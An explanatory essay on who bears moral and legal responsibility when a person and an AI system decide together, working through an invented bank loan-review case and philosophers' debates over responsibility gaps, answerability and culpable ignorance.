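# Who is responsible when a human and an AI system decide together

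## What it means to be responsible for a decision made with a machine

In many decisions now, an AI system produces a score, a recommendation or a plan, and a person accepts it, changes it or lets it through. These are joint decisions, because the outcome depends on both the system's output and what the person does, or fails to do, about it. When a joint decision harms someone, responsibility may fall on the person, the organisation that employs her, the company that built the system, several of these together or, as some philosophers argue, nobody. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all written about the problem, but they often use "responsible" to mean different things.

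An invented example will help distinguish the meanings of "responsible". A bank uses an AI system to assess 240 loan applications a day, and the system recommends granting half and refusing half. One employee, the reviewer, must confirm or reverse each recommendation before the applicant hears anything. She has two minutes for each, which fills an eight-hour day without a break. One day the system recommends refusing an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The reviewer confirms the refusal, and the applicant loses her deposit on a van.

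Four parties might bear some responsibility: the reviewer, the manager who set the two minutes, the bank that bought the system and decided how to use it, and the developer that built it.

### Cause, role, liability and blame

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsible", and writers on AI still use his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reworks it into causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

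Causal responsibility means being a cause, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The system's recommendation, the reviewer's confirmation and the bank's rule that a confirmed recommendation is final together suffice for the refusal, but no two of them suffice without the third. All three are therefore causes, and so, further back, are the developer's choice of training data and the manager's timetable. Software easily counts as a cause under this test, as does a storm. The test produces a long, unranked list of causes, and being on the list does not prove fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She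 caused the explosion but may well not deserve blame for it.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The reviewer's job is to catch bad recommendations, and the manager's is to arrange the work so that she can. The bank ought to understand the system it has bought, and the developer ought to test what it sells. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these duties "prospective", because they exist before anyone makes a decision, and calls the judgement on someone after the event "retrospective". A doctor has to prescribe the right drug and the patient has to take it correctly, whether or not anything goes wrong.

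Confusing duty with blame makes it easy to reason badly after an accident: it was her job to catch the error, the error got through, so she is to blame. Porter and colleagues object that holding the duty is not enough to deserve blame, because other conditions also have to hold, and that the duty itself may have been a poor one. They say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the time and support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The manager's two written instructions, "Check every recommendation properly" and "finish 240 files today", seem to conflict in this way.

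Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that this harm fell within the scope of the duty. Some liability requires no personal fault. An employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee commits, and a producer for harm caused by a defective product. The bank could therefore owe money even if nobody on its board did anything shameful. The reviewer could also deserve blame without being legally liable.

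That reproach belongs to moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or its outcome.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers divide moral responsibility further. Gary Watson's 1996 essay, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separated attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses her own judgement or values. Other people hold her accountable when they demand certain conduct of her and treat her worse if she falls short. Because worse treatment can hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third conception, answerability. A person is answerable when it is appropriate to demand reasons from her.

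Suppose the reviewer opened the file, saw that the applicant was self-employed, and confirmed the refusal because she thought self-employed people were a bad risk. The refusal then expresses her own view and is fully attributable to her, even though the software reached the same decision first. If she instead confirmed it without opening the file, as she had with the previous thirty, the refusal expresses no view of the applicant, and at most expresses how important she thought it was to check.

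The reviewer is still answerable for the refusal. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, Angela Smith (2012) argues that people can be asked to justify even many of their failures to notice things, because what a person overlooks often reflects what she thinks matters. Smith also separates justifying from explaining. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because nobody is short for a reason she could defend. "The system recommended it" likewise explains how the refusal came about but gives the applicant no reason why she should not have the loan. The applicant can fairly ask the reviewer why she did not open the file. "I had two minutes" may be a fairly good answer, and the applicant can then take her complaint to the manager.

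Accountability means having to explain a decision to others and facing consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Here the bank is the obvious party to hold accountable, because it can reopen the application and change the timetable.

Smith denies that these are three kinds of responsibility. She thinks answerability is the only kind, and that accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to another person. Shoemaker's evidence for the split includes a mother who goes on caring for a son she judges worthless. He thinks her care shows something about who she is, even though she could not give reasons for it. Smith replies that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son, but Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters less for loans, because everybody expects reasons for a credit decision,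 unlike for a mother's love.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for someone to be a fitting target of blame. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow.

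Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, of the fourth century BCE, which excuses acts done under compulsion or because of ignorance. An act is compelled only if its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries him off. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm is not compelled in this sense, because he chooses to do it given the storm, even though nobody would choose it in the abstract. A reviewer who hurries because she fears for her job is much closer to the captain than to the man in the wind. The pressure may reduce the blame, but the act is still hers. Ignorance is an excuse only when it concerns the particular circumstances, not right and wrong, as when a man who means to show how a catapult works sets it off.

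The reviewer did not know that this applicant was creditworthy, and ignorance of that kind can excuse. But she did know that she was refusing someone a loan, that wrong refusals hurt people, and that she could have reversed the recommendation. Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some hold that the person must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could follow. Others think it is enough to believe that somebody might come to harm. The disagreement matters greatly for AI because the people who build and use these systems can often predict the kind of error but almost never the particular case.

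Recklessness or negligence can defeat either excuse. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) accept loss of control as an excuse only if recklessness did not cause it, and ignorance only if negligence did not. Aristotle also sets these limits. He observes that lawgivers punish people for ignorance caused by carelessness, because they had the power to take care, and double the penalty for a drunken offender, because he could have stayed sober. On lost control, he gives the example of a person who cannot call back a stone he has thrown, though it was in his power to throw it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives modern examples. A driver who knows he has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure had no control at the moment of the crash, but he had it when he got into the car. A driver who jumps a red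 light without knowing the rule should have known it.

In the bank case, the same reasoning applies to what the manager did before the decision. Suppose the developer's manual warned that the system underrates people with short credit histories, and the manager filed it unread. His ignorance of the flaw does not excuse him. Holly Smith, a philosopher who wrote on culpable ignorance in the 1980s, called an act like filing the manual unread a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant when he acts later.

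The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this reasoning can lead to a regress. If blame for an ignorant act depends on blame for the earlier act that caused the ignorance, and blame for that act also requires awareness, then the manager is to blame only if he knew he was doing wrong when he filed the manual. If he didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier failure. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, among others, conclude from this regress that blame always requires a person who, at some point in the history, acted while believing that he should not. Few managers believe they are doing wrong when they file a manual, so on this view most people who do harm in ignorance are not to blame.

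Most philosophers think the argument goes wrong, though they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is blameworthy when a person could reasonably have been expected to do better and failed through vices such as laziness or overconfidence, whether or not he saw them as vices. Alexander Guerrero thinks that acting while unsure whether the act is permissible can be enough for blame. On either view, the manager would be to blame if he had an inkling that the manual mattered. On Guerrero's view, a reviewer who suspects that she is confirming bad refusals and carries on would also be to blame. The strict view is logical, but it would excuse so much ordinary carelessness, with or without computers, that it is hard to accept as an account of blame.

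### Where the person stands

A person's control and knowledge depend partly on where the organisation puts her in the decision process. The bank could have chosen any of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | At the bank | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | A loan officer assesses each application herself and may consult the system's recommendation | No decision |
| A person must approve | The reviewer confirms or reverses each recommendation | No decision |
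| A person monitors and can stop it | Decisions go out automatically while the reviewer watches and can halt them | The system's decision stands |
| The system acts alone within set limits | The bank fixes a maximum loan, and the system decides every application below it | The system's decision stands |

Engineers and officials often reduce a person's role to one of three phrases. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A person is in the loop if the cycle cannot finish without her, on the loop if it finishes unless she interrupts, and out of the loop if it finishes without her. Usage varies, but "in the loop" usually covers both advice and approval. This is unfortunate because an adviser's recommendation is one input among several, while a reviewer with 240 recommendations to approve starts from an answer and needs a reason to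 depart from it.

Even a system that only gives advice takes some of the judgment away from the person it advises. Habli and colleagues examined the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the final choice, but the system has already interpreted the data, using only the electronic record. Some fluid losses never enter that record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient whom any doctor can see is waterlogged. Doctors can either work out their own view of each case, in which case the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which weakens both their control and their knowledge. The loan reviewer has the same choice and two minutes to make it.

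Requiring a person's approval does not fully restore that person's responsibility either. In the handbook chapter's example, a soldier orders a drone to fire after it reports that it has found a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has led it to the wrong man. The chapter suggests that most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had fired a pistol, because he relied on information from the drone.

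The difficulty with monitoring is time. Porter and colleagues note that drivers of automated cars have to agree to take over immediately when the car requires it, though they often have too little time to do so effectively. When the system acts alone, people control it almost entirely through the limits they set beforehand, which puts whoever chose those limits in the position of Aristotle's stone-thrower. None of these labels settles how much a person can really do. We need evidence to know, for example, whether two minutes is long enough to catch the system's mistakes.

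### Many hands

Whichever arrangement the bank picks, several people will have contributed to the refusal. This creates a difficulty older than AI, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands. In government, so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and how voluntarily each had acted, and then to examine the excuses each could offer.

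This also happens outside government, as when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 and nearly 200 people died. The handbook chapter lists some of the people involved: an assistant boatman who had gone to sleep and left the doors open, a person who had not checked them, and designers who had built the ship without certain lights. Several people were responsible, but nobody could easily say who was responsible for which part, or to what degree.

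In the bank case, the reviewer could say they only confirmed the system's recommendation, the manager that they only passed on a target, the bank that it relied on the developer, and the developer that it never saw the applicant. Thompson's method is to judge each excuse separately, and some will fail. The manager's excuse fails, for instance, because the manager could have asked for a second reviewer. In a many-hands case, people are to blame, and the difficulty is dividing the blame among them. A responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it, would be a different and more troubling problem. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems create such gaps.

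## The view that nobody is fully responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because she could learn from the manual what the machine would do and so had control of it. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society absorbs the loss.

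Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It films each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids similar ground if the crossing was difficult. It falls into a hole anyway. The technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and contained no mistakes, and that the vehicle acted on pictures it gathered after landing. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

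1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so the rules that govern their behaviour change after they leave the factory.
3. Neither the makers nor the users of such a machine can sufficiently predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
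4. So some of the harm these machines cause has no responsible party.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

Much of the paper defends the claim about prediction. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect it, find the error and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so its makers can test it but cannot tell from the weights what it will do. A system that learns by trial and error while in use is even harder to predict, because it must make some errors to learn, and its designer must allow them. Matthias's example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting.

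At the bank, the full argument applies only if the system keeps learning. If it updates every night using the day's repayments, the developer can say that the rule which counted against the van buyer did not exist when the bank bought the system. If the model stopped changing before the sale, the developer cannot say this, and the argument rests only on the difficulty of reading the weights.

Matthias considers adding a human reviewer but dismisses the idea in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He says nobody would need the system if an expert could check every diagnosis. The bank has both a system and a human reviewer because checking a recommendation for two minutes is cheaper than assessing an application from the beginning.

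### Weapons with ends of their own

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try: the programmer, the officer who ordered the aircraft into action, or the aircraft.

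Sparrow ties responsibility to autonomy. An autonomous agent's actions originate in it and reflect ends that it has, in some sense, chosen, so nobody else is responsible for them. On this view, the programmer is not responsible, because the attack came from the aircraft's ends and not from hers. Nor is the officer, who sent the aircraft but did not choose this attack. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow finds it difficult to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He therefore places even very advanced systems in a "grey area" between mechanisms and full moral agents.

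Sparrow then adds the premise that a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the people killed in it. He argues that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats the enemy like vermin, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

The premise about autonomy seems too strong. An officer who sends out soldiers he knows have murdered prisoners shares the blame when they do it again, although the soldiers are as autonomous as anyone. In any case, the argument does not apply to the bank. Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The loan system is much closer to these weapons than to his aircraft, because it has the same aim as the bank, which is to lend to people who repay.

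Sparrow accepts that requiring an operator to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, because battles keep getting faster and the operator will slow the weapon down. A bank that pays someone to confirm 240 recommendations a day has a similar reason to question whether it needs her.

### What is missing when there is a gap

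Suppose the bank admits its mistake, grants the loan and refunds the van deposit. The applicant may still want somebody to blame. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people in this position will increasingly have nobody they can properly blame. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more harm, people will keep looking, but the robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for this kind of blame. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability, where an insurance fund can pay compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

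*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether the wish for retribution deserves such respect. It classes the wish as a deontological intuition, one about what is right or deserved whatever the consequences, and uses an argument meant to undermine such intuitions. Even if the argument works, people will probably still want retribution. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Danaher warns this wish may fuel a search for a scapegoat. The reviewer is the obvious candidate if her name is on the refusal letter.

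Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | The reviewer cannot tell the applicant why the system recommended refusal |
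| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their decisions to citizens | No gap at a private bank, but a state lender would have one if only its contractor understood the system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The manager thinks his only duty is to clear 240 files |

Their "moral accountability" is close to what Shoemaker and Smith call answerability. For public accountability, they cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who ran welfare systems for some US states and could not or would not explain the mistakes. The list is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a compensation scheme would pay the applicant but would not make the manager any less indifferent.

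Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that AI created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and corporations already had it. This claim depends partly on how they define the gap, because they count the problem of many hands as a source of it. But in cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise* somebody is to blame, and cases where everyone has a good excuse are rarer.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply to Sparrow that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their argument, society accepts that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller argue that AI systems that fail as rarely as technology allows should be treated the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that we know roughly what reasonable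 care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is disputed. They also worry about letting engineers set the standard. Courts once relied exclusively on doctors' opinions to decide whether a doctor had been negligent, and have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased towards the profession.

### Whose judgement the decision expresses

Matthias and Sparrow write about machines that act, whereas the bank's system only recommends and a person makes the final choice. Jannik Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a gap can still arise, because the decision may not express the judgement of the person who makes it. He calls this an attributability gap.

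Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity, values a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. When she reads every application herself, these preferences make the decision hers. If she instead follows an AI system's ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against education, the choice reflects values she has never endorsed. The gap occurs when a tool's built-in values significantly influence the outcome and the user has not accepted them as her own, even if the ranking contains no error.

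The bank's system can hide such a value in a single number. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 when a customer repays a loan and loses £4,000 when she defaults. Lending then pays on average only if the chance of default is below 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the expected gain and the expected loss are both £800. The developer sets the system to recommend refusal above that line, and the system puts the van buyer's chance of default at 25 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. If the reviewer thought avoiding a wrong refusal was worth another £1,000, the line would move to 33 per cent and the van buyer would get her loan. But the reviewer may not know that there is a line, and when she confirms the refusal she carries out a judgement she would have rejected.

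Zeiser accepts that someone who relies on an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence even if she cannot justify her decision, as the reviewer might if she never opened the file. The refusal would not become the reviewer's own if she merely happened to agree with the 20 per cent line, because Zeiser says she must have had some insight into the values the system was using.

He considers several remedies. The developer could show the reviewer the system's values so that she can endorse them, or let her adjust them. The developer could also have the system report facts without recommending anything, but this helps less than one might expect. Even if the screen shows only "25 per cent chance of default", somebody has decided what counts as default, whose records to learn from and which standard of fairness to apply.

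Part of this problem predates computers. A loan officer working without them also applies a policy that she did not write and may dislike. Zeiser admits that people always rely on judgements made by others, such as the scientists whose studies they use. But he sees a difference with AI, because developers make many value judgements while building a system, often by intuition and without recording them. An officer can at least read a lending manual and object to it. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much the person understands, and Zeiser leaves open which decisions need a human author. Many applicants for a small loan would probably accept a correct decision without one.

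Laura Crompton's *The Decision-Point-Dilemma* (2021) raises the related problem that an AI system can influence its user without anyone intending it. The reviewer sees "refuse" before she reads the file. She then takes the applicant's irregular income as a warning sign, though she might otherwise have thought it normal for someone self-employed. She believes that she has reached her own view. In Zeiser's summary, Crompton argues that it becomes hard to find a purely human "decision-point", and that it is doubtful whether we should blame users whose psychological biases lead them to over-rely on the system, a tendency known as automation bias.

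Influence alone cannot remove responsibility, since people are still responsible for decisions they make after listening to a colleague. Crompton's argument is stronger if the reviewer does not know about the influence and could not resist it even if she knew. But a manager can know about it, and can have her read the file before she sees the recommendation.

### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

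Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think that in cases like the bank's there should often be a human reviewer, so that someone is directly responsible for each decision. They compare April, a Black applicant whom an automated hiring system rejects because of her race and sex, with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, she is in the same moral position as Berta. That seems wrong, because many people helped to set up and use the system that harmed April.

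Adding a person to the decision is not enough to make someone fully responsible for it. Suppose Herbert, a human resources manager, follows the system's recommendation and rejects April. An accreditation body has approved the system, and he has good reason to think it unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting her, but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. On Baum and colleagues' account of the knowledge condition, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

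In Baum and colleagues' main case, Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the applications himself and puts April in the top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, and his own reasons are good but not conclusive. Whether he keeps her or drops her, his choice is arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for it.

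Herbert needs the system's reasons to find out whether his disagreement with it is about the facts or about how much they should count. Reasons would also help the loan reviewer. Suppose she wants to grant the van buyer's loan because three years of invoices show a steady income, but the system recommends refusal. If the screen gives "three missed payments last year" as the reason, she can check whether the applicant missed them. If it gives "short credit history", she can ask whether a short history should count so heavily. She could have learned from the manual, which the manager filed unread, that it should not.

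Baum and colleagues think some other explanations are less useful. For example, a reviewer who is told "With two more years of credit history, the system would have recommended the loan" learns that the length of the history mattered but not how. The system might have treated the short history as a reason against lending, or as grounds for ignoring a reason to lend.

Extracting reasons from a neural network is difficult, and the network may not contain anything that closely resembles them. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar cases, and reading the reasons from that. The reviewer would then rely on an approximation, which might be wrong about the case she is reviewing. She also has only two minutes, and explanations take time to read.

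The argument also depends on a dilemma that is weaker than it looks. Baum and colleagues say that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when the person agrees with it and undermines her responsibility when she disagrees. But agreement from a system that makes different mistakes from hers is useful evidence that she is right. When they disagree, she can telephone the applicant or pass the file to a senior colleague instead of guessing. If the bank allows neither, it has made her choice arbitrary and can fairly take much of the blame. Baum and colleagues accept that track records sometimes help to settle who is right, though these can be hard to establish in hiring. They are somewhat easier to establish in lending because the bank finds out which borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

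### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the case

Most of these arguments depend on someone being unable to know what a system would do or why. Their strength therefore depends partly on how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it, which is disputed.

Suppose the bank's tests showed that 5 per cent of the people the system refuses would have repaid. With 120 refusals a day, that is six people a day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. Nobody can tell in advance which people these will be, but the bank knows roughly how many there will be.

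Matthias rejects figures of this kind. Even if 97 per cent of elevators work within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, that does not guarantee against errors, so it does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But we do not normally need a guarantee to hold someone responsible. Nobody would excuse a man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway on the grounds that he cannot say which car he will hit. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further, saying that a commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable when it kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

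Baum and colleagues set a stricter standard. They say that to be even indirectly responsible for a particular output, someone must have been able to foresee it and must not have the excuse of having done her best. The foresight requirement seems too demanding, for the reason the bricks example shows. The requirement about doing one's best is much more plausible. If a second reviewer would have cut wrong refusals from six a day to two, and the bank didn't hire one in order to save the wages, it does not have that excuse. If nothing affordable would have helped, and officers working without the system would have wrongly refused twelve people a day, it probably does. But then the bank is excused because the risk was worth taking, not because the machine was unpredictable.

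Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly it is described. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. Perhaps nobody foresaw the galloping, but anyone who lets a robot run around a home with children can foresee a collision. If the description is broad enough, somebody always foresaw the harm, so a sensible limit is that the description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Knowing that the system may make mistakes suggests very little, but a manager who knows that it underrates people with short credit histories can tell which files need more than two minutes.

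On this test, people can be responsible for a harm even if they could not predict its details, though perhaps not if nobody could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm. Baum and colleagues would reply that the applicant can blame the manager for running a process that was bound to refuse some people wrongly, but that she also wants someone to blame for refusing her in particular, and there may be nobody. Other philosophers doubt that even this smaller gap in responsibility exists, and some think AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few.

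## The view that people remain responsible

Philosophers who doubt that AI leaves a troubling gap in responsibility rely on three independent arguments. The first is that people chose to build the system, buy it and rely on it, so they are responsible for what follows. The second is that people can take on responsibility they did not already have. The third is that although some harms are no one's fault, we do not always need someone to blame, because there are other ways to get what is valuable about holding people responsible.

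### Choosing to use the system

Helen Smith, Giles Birchley and Jonathan Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, apply the argument from choice to medicine. In their version of the control and knowledge conditions, the agent must have been free to act otherwise, and a reasonable person must have been able to foresee the consequences. Nobody forces a software company to sell systems that advise doctors. The company knows that its system will sometimes be wrong and that doctors will sometimes follow its mistaken advice. It may be unable to predict a particular mistake, but Smith and colleagues call such mistakes "foreseeably unforeseeable" and think that this is enough to meet the knowledge condition. On this view, the unpredictability that Matthias treats as the maker's excuse is a known hazard of a product that the maker chose to sell.

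Their example is a system that predicted which people with pneumonia were likely to die, though it was never used on patients. Hospitals normally send asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, where treatment works so well that they die less often than other patients. The system learned from hospital records to predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics. A hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. Smith and colleagues think the doctor and the company could share responsibility for a death that followed, because neither would have made sure that somebody recognised the patient as high-risk.

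Some people have more choice than others. Smith and colleagues imagine that a national health body approves a system, the hospital pays for it, the doctor's insurer expects her to use it and the patient asks for it. She can still refuse, but only by resisting all of them. The loan reviewer has even less choice, because her job is to check the system's recommendations. The argument from choice therefore counts most heavily against the bank, which could have kept its loan officers, and against the developer. The developer could warn the bank that the system makes mistakes, but Smith and colleagues accept that a warning removes only some of a company's responsibility, because the company can foresee that the people checking its system will miss things.

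The argument is weaker when the system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. The applicant can still ask the bank to defend its choice, but it is hard to see what she could blame the bank for.

### Responsibility abundance

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that people can be responsible even for harm they caused without fault. He does not base this on their having chosen to use AI. He concludes that AI produces "responsibility abundance", in which a great many people are responsible for the same harm and the difficulty is deciding how to deal with them all.

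Kiener starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him would be behaving appallingly. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened and what precautions he took, even if they already know he was careful, because they may need to hear it from him. It may be enough for him to answer, "I did my best and could not have prevented it."

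Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it requires no fault. He gives a sufficient condition for it, with two parts:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The driver meets both, since everyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people. Kiener uses an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why the driver still owes something after taking every precaution. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and could not, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to keep the child safe, and the next best thing now includes answering to the parents.

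Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that his argument is not a proof and offers it as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver. Comparing the driver with a passer-by supports Kiener, because it suggests that we expect more than sympathy from the driver. Either would lack sympathy if he shrugged at the child's death, but the parents could demand an explanation only from the driver.

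When an autonomous lorry kills a pedestrian, many people are in the position a driver would otherwise occupy. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for weaknesses, designers decided which alerts the user would see, and executives decided how much to spend on safety. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener holds each of them answerable for all of it. He follows Michael Zimmerman in distinguishing full responsibility from sole responsibility, so adding another responsible person does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

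In another version, however, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's back-up system would have done the same if they had not. Only Dan is answerable for this crash, because the fault in Carol's system never took effect. She may be answerable separately for building a faulty back-up.

At the bank, the reviewer, the manager, the person who set the 20 per cent line and the developer's testers all contributed to the wrong refusal, and all had some obligation to guard against wrong refusals. Suppose that thirty people are answerable for each of the 1,500 wrong refusals in a year. If every wrongly refused applicant demanded an explanation from all thirty, they would owe 45,000 explanations. Kiener sees a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

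The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. The applicant could reasonably start with the manager, because he set the two minutes and can change them. Kiener allows that people who are more responsible may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. An organisation could avoid most of the 45,000 explanations by deciding in advance who explains each part of the process.

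It is harder to say whether Kiener has closed the gap that worried Sparrow, who wanted someone to put on trial. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but that is not a gap because nobody needs to be. He thinks that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why we would also need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault. This is persuasive for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but someone who thinks killing surrendered soldiers calls for punishment will not accept an explanation and an apology instead.

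### Volunteering to be responsible

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that, where nobody is already responsible for what autonomous weapons do, a sufficiently senior officer or politician should voluntarily accept responsibility in advance, including for acts she did not order or expect. They call this "blank check" responsibility and would make it a condition of holding the post. They compare it to medical consent, in which a patient who agrees to an operation accepts some responsibility for its risks, and to starting a job, which brings new duties.

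Champagne and Tonkens include blame and punishment in what the officer accepts. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame presupposes a fault, which he defines as a harmful or wrongful act, or a failure to do what was required, without justification or excuse. If a weapon kills prisoners although the officer took every reasonable precaution, she has committed no fault, and her declaration cannot create one, just as declaring oneself worthy of hatred does not make hatred fitting. If she sent the weapon into combat with badly written rules of engagement, she is to blame for that whether or not she declared anything.

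The law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, but Kiener argues that this does not show the officer could accept punishment, because such offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on whoever profits most from the dangerous activity. Killing prisoners is not a minor offence, and the officer is not the main beneficiary of the war.

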